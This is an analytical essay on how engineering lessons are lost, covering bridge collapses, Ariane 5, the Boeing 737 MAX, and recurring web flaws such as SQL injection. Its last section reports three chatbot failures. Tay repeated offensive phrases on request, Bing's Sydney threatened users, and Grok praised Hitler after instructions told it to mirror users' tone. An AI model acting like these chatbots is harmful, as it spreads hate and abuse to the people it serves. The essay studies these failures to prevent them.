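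The Tay Bridge fits this pattern least well, since its individual spans were no longer than those of other bridges of the time. Its engineer, Thomas Bouch, allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that may have struck it on the night it fell with a train and 75 passengers. The president of the court of inquiry called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained." Wind was a familiar danger by 1879, so Bouch may have missed an existing lesson, but bad construction and maintenance are not a new type of structural behaviour.

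Tacoma is therefore the only clear case of a forgotten lesson among the five. Sibly and Walker wrote that "the bases of the design methods were forgotten", but engineers cannot forget a limit that nobody has discovered. They can still forget how far they have tested a method. At Quebec, a note that tests had covered only ordinary columns would have given the designers a reason to test a large column first, though it would not have predicted the buckling. AI developers could keep a similar record of the models and tasks on which a safety method has worked, so that later engineers know when they are going beyond them.

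### Testing the thirty-year cycle

Sibly and Walker noticed that the failures came about thirty years apart and suggested that a communication gap between generations of engineers might explain the interval. They offered the timing only as "a point for discussion" and accepted that it might be a coincidence.

In 1993 Petroski used the pattern to predict that the next major failure would come around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run directly from the towers to the deck. The forecast was reasonable because designers had originally intended such bridges for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s spans were approaching 3,000 feet. Cables were also shaking unexpectedly in wind and rain, and engineers were adding dampers to one bridge after another, much as they had added stays and ties in the 1930s.

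The predicted collapse did not happen. In 2004 Petroski offered two footbridges as the predicted failure instead, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, though neither fell. The Paris bridge closed on its opening day in 1999 because it swayed. The London bridge closed after three days in June 2000 and reopened in February 2002 with dampers.

These footbridges do fit the mechanism. People push slightly sideways as they walk, and designers had ignored this force because it had never mattered before. On the new bridges, the pushes came at close to the structure's natural rate of sway. Once the deck began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more. Protesters had already set the Auckland Harbour Bridge swaying in 1975, and a crowd did the same to the Golden Gate Bridge in 1987. As at Tacoma, engineers had evidence of the danger,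 but footbridge engineers generally considered these cases anomalies and did not think the evidence applied to their own bridges.

The footbridges are much weaker support for the timing. Petroski had forecast a dramatic failure of a different type of bridge, and he widened the definition after the date had passed. In an article published by the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006), he wrote that the Millennium Bridge might have fulfilled the forecast, or that the real failure might be late. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he said in Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* that the date "might still be in the range". He later excluded that collapse because its cause was undersized connecting plates. A forecast this flexible is very hard to prove wrong. It puts the next failure around 2030, which will be a fair test only if someone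 decides beforehand which bridges and years count.

The original dates do look remarkably regular. The intervals between them are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years, with a mean of 30.75. Suppose that collapses really came at random with that mean. The chance that a given interval would last between 28 and 33 years is then

e^(−28/30.75) − e^(−33/30.75) ≈ 0.060

The chance that four in a row would do so is this number multiplied by itself four times, or about 1 in 75,000.

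That calculation overstates how unlikely the spacing is, because it takes the range of 28 to 33 years from the same data it tests. A more conservative test fixes the first and last collapses at 1847 and 1970 and places the other three at random between them. The chance that every gap would be at least 28 years is then (1 − 4 × 28/123)³, or about 1 in 1,400. That would still be impressive if there were no other collapses to choose from.

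But Sibly and Walker had 143 accidents to choose from, and there are about 464 million ways to pick five of them. Among that many combinations, a pattern with odds of 1 in 75,000 should turn up thousands of times. Sibly and Walker chose prominent failures with a similar explanation rather than searching every combination for a regular one. That narrows the field a great deal, but they still had to decide what counted as prominent and similar.

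Small changes to those decisions ruin the pattern. Leaving out the Tay Bridge, which barely fits the mechanism, creates a gap of 60 years between the Dee and Quebec. Adding the suspension bridges that fell at Wheeling in 1854 and Niagara in 1889 also breaks up the spacing. A better test would set the criteria in advance and apply them to a large collection of cases, such as the 360 collapses from around the world in Imhof's *Bridge Collapse Database*. Most of the entries are brief descriptions, though, so researchers would first have to work out why each bridge fell.

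The thirty-year interval is therefore not solid enough to convert into a shorter one for AI, even if turnover does set the pace.

Most bridge failures have more ordinary causes. Lee and colleagues collected 1,062 failures in the United States between 1980 and 2012. Floods caused 28%, scour (water washing away the ground around the foundations) caused 19%, and collisions caused 15%. Wind caused under 2%. They traced only 21 failures to design errors, although they caution that such errors are hard to identify without a detailed investigation. The process that Sibly and Walker described probably explains few bridge failures, though it may explain some of the most famous ones.

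Ordinary dangers can also go unexamined for a long time. After a ship brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in March 2024, Schafer, Sangree and Shields (2026) did the first comprehensive study of the risk of ship strikes to major American bridges, and found that the risk was high for 54 of them. They could use a method for assessing the danger that the association of state highway officials already had.

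## How reused aviation software carried forgotten assumptions

Bridge designers reused a method of calculation without knowing its limits. Programmers can go further and reuse the working part itself, because code is easy to copy. This is often sensible, because code that has run for years without trouble is usually safer than new code. But that record covers only the conditions in which the code has run. The original programmers may have left out a check that those conditions made unnecessary, and a later reader may not be able to tell why it is missing. If the conditions change, the code can fail even though nobody has altered it.

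Official inquiries documented two examples in detail: a European rocket, whose guidance software is closely related to an aircraft's, and the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, less than 40 seconds after its main engine began to ignite. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in software that engineers had kept almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

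The software ran in a guidance unit that measured the rocket's direction and movement and sent the measurements to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. Before launch, while the rocket stood still, the unit aligned itself by working out which way was down and which was north. The alignment code served no purpose after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds, without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it "for commonality reasons". The Board presumed the engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked.

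The alignment code calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, and Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the code failed to convert this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer because the value exceeded 32,767, the largest number a 16-bit integer can hold.

The unit's computer then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit had been running the same code on the same flight, so it had shut down too, a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit then sent a diagnostic pattern to the rocket's main computer, which treated it as flight data. The main computer swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had never happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air, which tore its boosters loose, and this set off the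 self-destruct system.

A few lines of code could have caught the error. The engineers had looked for conversions that might fail this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, partly because they wanted to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity. They reasoned that the other three could not grow too large, either for physical reasons or because the margin of safety was wide. The horizontal value did stay within range on Ariane 4. But the source code did not mention the engineers' reasoning, and the Board concluded that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

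The project's partners also passed up two chances to find the problem. They agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. In 1992 they dropped a plan to include real guidance units in simulations of the whole flight, partly because they considered the units fully qualified. The Board accepted their technical arguments but thought it risky to assume that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

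Of the four causes of a repeated failure, "lost" fits best. The engineers knew that a conversion could fail and how to prevent it, since they had protected four others, but their reason for leaving some conversions unprotected did not reach later reviewers. However, the Board also found that nobody had fully worked out how large the horizontal value could become after lift-off, so later engineers could not have recovered that part of the rationale from any file.

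The Board recommended that engineers identify every hidden assumption in the flight software, check each one against the limits of the equipment, and give the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code itself. It did not blame staff turnover, and an organisation can forget why it made a decision even if nobody leaves.

### How MCAS grew

In 2011 Boeing faced a more fuel-efficient rival from Airbus and decided to update its 737, a design from 1967, instead of developing a new aircraft. The updated plane, the 737 MAX, had larger engines, which Boeing had to mount further forward and higher to keep them clear of the ground. This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If this angle is too high, the wing loses lift and the plane stalls. In one test manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed, pilots felt the control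 column slacken, although the rules required its resistance to increase smoothly.

Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the role of MCAS grew. The first version acted only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane also handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

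The extended version had to work at the ordinary G-force of level flight, so it could no longer require high G-force as a check against false alarms. The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. A single faulty sensor could now make the software push the nose down when the plane was flying normally.

### The four-second pilot

Boeing relied on pilots to handle such a fault and assumed they would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome. Moving it the full 2.5 degrees took about nine seconds, after which MCAS could activate again.

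The four seconds, one to recognise a fault and three to react, came from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities examined this guidance in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had written it for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The three seconds dated from decades earlier, when crews constantly watched the autopilot. The panel found no studies supporting the numbers and cited NASA research in which airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the event. Much as Ariane's engineers had reused code, Boeing reused a number without the conditions that had once made it reasonable.

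Boeing had its own evidence that the number could be wrong. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that Boeing recorded this finding in an internal document in 2015 and repeated it in updates until 2018, but never told the FAA.

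The assumed response time also affected how dangerous Boeing considered a fault. Its safety analysis classed one MCAS failure as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", so the probability of that failure could be no higher than one in ten million. Boeing met this target partly by assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance that the plane would be in the relevant part of its flight range, so the system itself had to meet a target of only one in ten thousand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

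Boeing's rating did not require a second sensor, though a "catastrophic" rating should have required one, because under FAA guidance no single failure should lead to a catastrophe. If Boeing had assumed that a pilot might need ten seconds to respond, its own simulator result would have led to a catastrophic rating.

The first crash was Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, which killed all 189 people on board. A bad sensor had made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. The plane had had the same fault a day earlier, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn what had saved the plane. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people.

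### The tanker that compared two sensors

Boeing had already used a version of MCAS on military refuelling tankers based on its 767 airliner. After the crashes, several news outlets reported that the tanker version compared readings from two sensors.

There is good evidence for that report. The US Air Force, which flies the KC-46 tanker, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the tanker's MCAS "compares the two readings". Boeing confirmed that the tankers use two sensor inputs but would not say which sensors provide them, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing’s 767 Tankers Also Use Augmented Pitch System* (2019). The claim that MCAS compares the inputs therefore rests on the Air Force's statement. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure lists other safeguards that the MAX lacked.

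| Feature | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor inputs | Two | One at a time |
| Number of pushes | One per activation | Repeated |
| Strength | Limited, easier to counteract | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement |
| How pilots stop it | Pull back on the stick | Follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser |

The reason the safeguards did not carry over is less clear. *Before 737 MAX, Boeing’s Flight-Control System Included Key Safeguards* (Sider and Tangel, 2019) reports that engineers who had worked on the tanker suggested MCAS to the MAX team. Boeing told the reporters it was not aware that anyone had considered using both sensors on the MAX. Former Boeing engineers said that other systems on earlier 737s also relied on single sensors. The MAX team may therefore have taken the idea for MCAS from the tanker and the sensor arrangement from the older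 737s, where a false reading could do less harm.

Ariane's engineers reused code but lost track of why it had been safe, and the MAX's engineers reused a design idea without the features that had made it safer. A standard for writing software correctly, such as aviation's DO-178C, does little to prevent either mistake, because both programs largely met their specifications.

### Forgetting, cost and oversight at Boeing

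The rule against depending on a single part was old, and the tanker shows that Boeing had a remedy for the problem behind the MAX crashes. It is less clear whether Boeing's people overrode the rule or did not realise that it applied.

In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who also did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, the same engineer raised a concern about MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing's experts discussed both problems and decided that pilots could manage them with familiar techniques. Another engineer wrongly assured a colleague that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor was faulty. The chief project engineer approved the design without knowing that it used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

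The person who approved the design did not know its main weaknesses, and others who knew of them thought the pilots were an adequate safeguard, so this is not a clear case of an override. The simulator result is closer to one, because Boeing's engineers knew that a slow response could be catastrophic and wrote this down several times, but kept planning for a fast response.

The evidence of cost pressure is stronger than the evidence of forgetting. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS, and noted in the minutes that calling it a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact". They decided to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016, hours after senior managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA for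 permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful.

Boeing denies hiding MCAS and points out that it repeatedly described the system to regulators as new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review partly supports this, finding that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS. But Boeing had spread the details across many documents and did not update some of them after the 2016 extension. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists faulty design assumptions among the committee's main factors, alongside production pressure and a culture of concealment. Cost pressure explains why Boeing played down the changes, but the outdated assumption about pilots better explains why engineers who examined the sensor problem thought the plane was safe.

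The panel also found that some Boeing engineers described their work as meeting individual certification requirements, without necessarily understanding the safety reasons behind them. A similar loss of rationale had affected Ariane. The rules encouraged this narrow view because they required a review only of the parts of an updated aircraft that had changed or were affected by a change. The angle-of-attack sensors met neither condition, because Boeing had kept them from the previous model and MCAS did not alter them. But MCAS depended on their readings, so the panel recommended extending reviews to parts that affect a change.

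FAA oversight was also weak. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing them had 45, including 24 engineers. The panel did not object to delegation as long as the FAA stayed involved. The FAA had not stayed involved with MCAS, and the panel believed the design would probably have been safer if it had.

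What happened with MCAS gives little support to the explanation that Boeing also lost the lesson because experienced engineers left. People inside the company raised the right concerns before certification, veterans of the tanker project were around to suggest using MCAS, and the simulator result stayed on file. Departures might still have left fewer people with the authority to insist on a second sensor, but testing that would require records of who left and what they had worked on, like those David and Brachet had for paramedics. The evidence of inexperience is somewhat better at the FAA, where some of the staff assigned to Boeing's programmes were new engineers with little background in airworthiness, though the panel could not establish how many.

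### What has changed

Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors, which brought it closer to the military version, as CNN (2019) reported. Boeing has since developed an enhanced angle-of-attack system that spares pilots a long checklist when a sensor fails. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) presents the system as a response to the two accidents and says the company will retrofit it to MAX models already in service.

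The certification rules have changed too. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the crew. In 2024 the FAA updated its rule on safety assessments for aircraft systems. An advisory group had recommended that update in 2001, but the FAA still had not made it when the MAX was certified.

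## Why web programmers repeat documented security errors

The facts that could have prevented the Ariane and 737 MAX accidents were deep in project documents. Web programmers can find their safety lessons far more easily. Yet they still often make the two best-known errors in their field, even though both have been public knowledge for decades, free guides explain how to avoid them, and the fix usually takes a line or two of code.

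### SQL injection and cross-site scripting

Most websites keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer under the name that a visitor types in. A programmer can build the command by joining pieces of text:

`"SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

If the visitor types Smith, the database looks for a customer called Smith. If the visitor types O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the name after the O, and the database reads the remaining letters as part of the command and reports an error. An attacker can instead type an apostrophe followed by valid SQL, which the database runs. Depending on the site, this may let the attacker log in as somebody else or copy the whole customer list. This flaw is called SQL injection, and it is the best-known injection flaw, a type of software error that lets outside data run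 as a command.

The remedy is to send the command and the data separately. The programmer writes

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?`

and passes the name as a separate value to fill the place of the question mark. The database then treats the name only as something to look for, whatever characters it contains. Programmers call this a parameterised query.

Cross-site scripting is a similar error in a web page. A site displays text that one visitor typed, such as a product review, without marking it as plain text. If the text contains a script, other visitors' browsers run it.

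The first public discussion of SQL injection came from rain.forest.puppy (1998), in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, an article in the Christmas Day issue of the hackers' magazine Phrack. The author was Jeff Forristal, who was writing about how to break into Windows servers when he noticed the problem, according to Kerner, in *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?*

Some programmers already had the remedy by then, because Java had offered parameterised queries since 1997. These queries took longer to reach small websites, many of which use the free database MySQL and the programming language PHP. MySQL added them in version 4.1, released for general use in October 2004, and PHP gained a matching interface the same year. But PHP kept its older MySQL interface, which had no parameters, until December 2015. For eleven years a beginner could learn either method, and both appeared to work.

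### How common the errors still are

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, ranks types of software flaw every year. Its latest ranking, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), is based on 39,080 public records of flaws published between June 2024 and June 2025. Cross-site scripting came first and SQL injection second.

The score for each type of flaw, as MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains, is

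score = 100 × frequency × severity

MITRE counts how many records belong to each type and rescales the counts so that the rarest type gets a frequency of 0 and the most common gets 1. It rescales average severity in a similar way. Because the scores are relative, they would stay the same if programmers halved their errors of every type.

In May 2023 criminals used SQL injection to steal data through MOVEit, a program that companies use to transfer files. The attacks affected thousands of organisations. In response, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued a *Secure by Design Alert* with the FBI in March 2024. CISA complained that manufacturers were still shipping the flaw even though it had been documented for two decades and effective remedies were available. It noted that others had considered such flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007, and urged senior executives to order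 a formal review of their companies' code.

A 2007 MITRE report introduced the term "unforgivable" for a flaw that results from a well-documented mistake and is obvious and trivially easy to exploit, according to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026). By that standard, three of today's ten most common types of flaw would already have been unforgivable two decades ago. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In August 2026, it reported that 41.5% of the entries belonged to types that had been in MITRE's ranking nearly every year since 2019.

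### How newcomers come to repeat an error

The best experiments on this question concern password storage, where the lesson is also old. If a website stores passwords in readable form, anyone who steals the database can use them. It should instead store a hash of each password, the result of a calculation that is very hard to reverse. Before hashing, it should add a random value called a salt to each password, so that two people with the same password get different hashes.

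For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn a working day to write the registration code for a social network. They asked ten to store the passwords securely and did not mention security to the other ten.

None of the ten unprompted students protected the passwords. Of the ten prompted students, seven hashed them, but only four met the researchers' standard for secure storage. Some of the others used outdated methods. One prompted student said "I'm lazy" to explain why they had stored the passwords in readable form.

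Not knowing the remedy explains only part of this. In interviews afterwards, six of the ten unprompted students showed a good understanding of hashing. Most of the unprompted group said the task hadn't asked for security or that they hadn't realised it was required. In an earlier pilot, a questionnaire that mentioned secure storage led some students to go back and add it. They knew the rule, and often the reason for it, but lacked the skill of noticing when it applied.

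Conversely, one student who could not explain hashing or salting still protected the passwords correctly, because the programming framework included a ready-made function for it. The rest of that student's program did not work.

The students knew they were in a study with no real users, which may have made them careless. Across this experiment and a second one with another 20 students, 28 failed to store passwords securely, and 15 of them said they would have stored them securely for a real employer. To test this claim, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers for a similar job, offering either €100 or €200 (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019).

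The freelancers' work was about as secure as the students'. Asking for security made a statistically significant difference. Doubling the pay had no detectable effect, but a sample of 43 could easily miss a modest one. Only 15 of the freelancers used a salt, according to Sophos News (2019). Several relied on Base64, an encoding that looks scrambled but that anyone can reverse. Such programmers may not realize their mistake, since *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) found that developers who stored passwords insecurely thought they were following best practice.

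Programmers also pick up errors by copying code. Copying can spread the correct method too, depending on the source. Every student in the two Bonn experiments who stored passwords securely had pasted in someone else's code. In an experiment described by Naiakshina's team, Acar and colleagues assigned developers different sources of help for writing an Android app. Those assigned Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, wrote less secure code.

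A much larger study, *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer and colleagues, 2017), searched 1,305,820 finished Android apps for copies of 1,161 insecure code snippets from Stack Overflow. It found security-related code from the site in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those, or roughly 197,000 apps, had at least one insecure snippet.

*A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* (2019) points out that this figure could be too low or too high as a measure of the danger. The researchers labelled code insecure only if they could demonstrate it, so they may have missed some insecure code. But an app might also use insecure code in a way that exposes nothing. Matching code also doesn't prove where a programmer got it, since two people can copy from the same third source.

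Some web programming tutorials teach security errors, especially SQL injection. *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery* (Unruh, Shastry and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the first five Google results for each of six phrases, such as "mysql tutorial". Nine of the 30 tutorials taught code with a security flaw, which was SQL injection in six and cross-site scripting in three. A beginner who followed one of those nine would have learned the error as the normal way to write the code.

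The researchers then searched 64,415 PHP projects on GitHub for code with the same structure as the flawed examples, allowing for changed variable names. They checked the 820 matches by hand and confirmed 117 flaws, 80% of them SQL injection. The table groups the flaws by how many GitHub users had starred the project, a rough measure of its popularity.

| Stars | Projects | Confirmed flaws | Flaws per 1,000 projects |
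| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 3 | 42,064 | 80 | 1.9 |
| 4 to 9 | 16,037 | 35 | 2.2 |
| 10 or more | 6,314 | 2 | 0.3 |

The most popular group would have had about 12 flaws instead of two if it had matched the other projects' rate. Unruh and colleagues suggest that better-known projects consistently used the newer database interfaces. That would explain the top group's lower rate, but not why the middle group did no better than the obscure projects.

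The evidence that programmers copied from these tutorials is weaker than it looks from the total. Only eight of the 117 flaws were exact copies, all from a single tutorial. Joining strings is the obvious way to build a query, so two programmers who have never seen the same page can easily write nearly identical code. A flawed tutorial may do harm mostly by failing to correct a mistake that a beginner would have made anyway.

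### Whether the field is forgetting

In 2001, Litchfield's *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages* already blamed SQL injection on "a lack of understanding, or even a complete ignorance" among programmers. The lesson was then about two years old and had not yet spread through the profession. The same complaint today could mean that later cohorts have forgotten what earlier ones knew, or that a large part of every cohort has never learned it.

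MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports over 3,000 more records of cross-site scripting than in the previous year's data, and almost 1,000 more of SQL injection. But records of most other types of flaw rose too, partly because people reported more flaws overall and partly because they classified them differently, so the increases don't show whether programmers are making these two errors more often.

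WordPress plug-ins, small add-ons for a popular website-building system, may account for a large share of the total. The Stack, a technology news site, reports 48,185 published records of flaws in 2025, including more than 8,000 of cross-site scripting. Security researcher Patrick Garrity told the site that the cross-site scripting records came mostly from WordPress plug-ins and older flaws. Patchstack, a company specialising in plug-in security, filed 7,007 records, far more than Microsoft or Google.

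Wordfence's *2024 Annual WordPress Security Report* (2025) counted 8,223 WordPress flaws in 2024, about 68% more than in 2023. Plug-in developers are unlikely to have become that much more careless in a year, so most of the increase probably came from more searching or more plug-ins. Flaws are also recorded by the date someone discovered them, which may be 15 years after the code was written. Records from 2025 are therefore poor evidence about programmers who joined the field recently.

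Attackers seem to use few of the flaws in MITRE's records. Only seven of the cross-site scripting records and four of the SQL injection records in the 2025 ranking were in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* re-ranks the types of flaw using only exploited flaws, 182 in total. In that list, cross-site scripting falls to tenth place and SQL injection drops out of the top ten.

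The underlying mistake is still harmful. Command injection, in which outside data run as a command to the computer's operating system, ranks first on the exploited list. It is the same error as SQL injection with a different target. MITRE cautions that some kinds of attack are harder to detect than others. The exploited cases include products from established companies. For example, CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* lists a 2025 SQL injection flaw in FortiWeb, a firewall that the security company Fortinet sells to protect websites.

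Another explanation is that vendors have little incentive to prevent these flaws because they seldom pay for the damage. CISA acknowledges that consumers and small businesses carry a disproportionate share of the burden, but it blames organisational culture for the persistence of the flaws. Help Net Security objects that CISA does not explain why years of voluntary pledges have achieved so little, or how to persuade vendors to take responsibility when doing so might make them legally liable.

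This supports Upwind's view that companies neglect security because doing so costs them little. The explanation works best for old code, because searching millions of lines for unsafe queries costs money. Google has nearly eliminated such flaws from its own software, but a smaller firm may see no reason to try. The explanation is weaker for new queries, since the safe version takes about as long to write as the unsafe one. Programmers who still join strings gain little by it, so habit or ignorance is a more plausible reason than cost. The freelancers' results fit this, since a simple request improved security and more money apparently did not.

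The MOVEit flaw is harder to classify. A remedy existed, but the attack alone does not show whether the programmers knew the rule or whether a manager had turned down a review.

To find out whether the field is forgetting, researchers would need to know what share of applications allow SQL injection. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 applications written one year have the flaw, and ten years later 1,000 of 10,000 do. The number of flawed applications has more than tripled, but the rate has fallen from 30% to 10%, so programmers have become better at avoiding the error. A rising rate would be a sign of forgetting, especially if it rose among newcomers while veterans' rate stayed the same.

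Nobody seems to have published such a rate for newly written applications, broken down by when their programmers entered the field. MITRE does not count applications. Unruh and colleagues did, but at only one point in time, and they looked only for flaws that resembled those in nine tutorials. Companies that test software for customers publish the share of applications in which they find each flaw. But those customers are not typical, because they care enough about security to pay for a test, and better scanning tools can raise the share even if the code has not changed.

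The experiments are better evidence than the counts because the researchers could watch people work and ask them to explain their choices. The experiments show that beginners and working freelancers often fail to apply a thoroughly documented lesson. But the Bonn researchers tested their students and freelancers within about two years of each other, and nobody ran the same test on programmers in 2004, who may have done just as badly.

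## Which lessons AI companies have had to relearn

Nobody has compared the errors of successive cohorts of AI developers, or of web programmers. But AI companies often publish an explanation when a product fails in public, so we can trace one lesson through several failures and ask each time why it wasn't followed. These explanations need to be read with some care, because a company would rather blame a technical mistake than a decision by its managers.

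### Chatbots that copy hostile users

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter in the style of a teenager. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack" by a coordinated group of users. It did not describe the weakness, but journalists soon noticed that Tay would repeat offensive phrases when told to.

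The lesson for later builders was that people will try to make a public chatbot produce vile messages, so a company should test it against hostile users and limit how far users can steer it.

Microsoft itself had the next failure, in February 2023, when it added a chatbot known internally as Sydney to its search engine Bing. In long conversations, Sydney threatened some users and declared its love for a journalist. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, published after the first week, gave two causes. The model could lose track of which question it was answering in sessions of 15 or more questions, and it sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft then capped conversations at five turns and soon raised the cap to six.

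Microsoft does not seem to have forgotten Tay. It released Bing Chat to a limited group first, and at the launch Sarah Bird, a leader of its responsible AI work, described a new method of searching for risks, according to TechHQ's *ChatGPT*. But the testers had not held conversations as long as users later did. In a statement quoted in TweakTown's *Microsoft 'neutered' Bing Chat after its AI threatened to carry out revenge*, Microsoft admitted that internal testing would not typically find such long sessions.

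So the builders probably didn't know about this particular danger, but the remedy was easy and took only days to introduce. Someone who had drawn the general lesson from Tay, that the public will push a chatbot much harder than its testers do, might have capped conversations from the start. The episode barely slowed Microsoft down. Fortune (2023) reported that the company brought the chatbot to phones less than a week after its main fixes.

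The third case involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update the night before had brought back retired instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. One was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. xAI found that this made Grok reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

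Twenty-nine months before xAI instructed its chatbot to copy users' tone, Microsoft had publicly described the danger of a chatbot doing this. In its Bing chatbot, the copying was an unwanted tendency of the model.

| Chatbot | How users shaped the replies | What the company did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tay, 2016 | It repeated phrases on request | Withdrew the chatbot |
| Sydney, 2023 | It copied their tone, especially in long chats | Capped the length of conversations |
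| Grok, 2025 | Its instructions told it to match the tone of posts | Removed the old instructions and rebuilt the system around them |

The technical causes were therefore different, and an engineer who had only blocked Tay's weakness would not have prevented either of the later failures. But the rationale for blocking it applied in all three cases, because a chatbot that picks up its tone from strangers will sometimes copy the worst-behaved ones.

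It is hard to say whether xAI lost this lesson or overrode it. If engineers had retired the instructions because they were dangerous, and a colleague who didn't know this switched them back on, then the lesson was lost in much the same way as the reasoning behind Ariane's unprotected code. But xAI did not explain why it had retired them. Its managers also wanted a blunter chatbot. PolitiFact reported that over the 4 July weekend the company added a published instruction for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Managers who ask for that may have accepted some risk that Grok would offend people, though not that it would praise Hitler.

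Outsiders could not properly check xAI's explanation. One of the instructions xAI blamed was for Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", but the programmer Willison (2025) pointed out that this line does not appear in the instruction history xAI had published.

There is better evidence that xAI was slow to learn the ordinary software lesson of reviewing changes before they go live. In February 2025, users found that someone had told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk, and an xAI executive blamed an employee who had changed the instructions without asking anyone. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and promised to stop employees from altering the instructions without review. The July change came through what xAI called "an upstream code path", meaning other software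 that feeds into Grok. Perhaps the new review covered the instructions but not the code that could replace them. If so, xAI's rule was too narrow, like the certification rules that let Boeing leave its angle-of-attack sensors out of a review.

The publicity then caused another problem when people asked Grok 4, a new version of the model, for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, and Willison quotes xAI's admission that the search turned up the "MechaHitler" meme. Engineers normally publicise a failure to help others avoid it, but a model that reads the web can also pick up the failure from the publicity.

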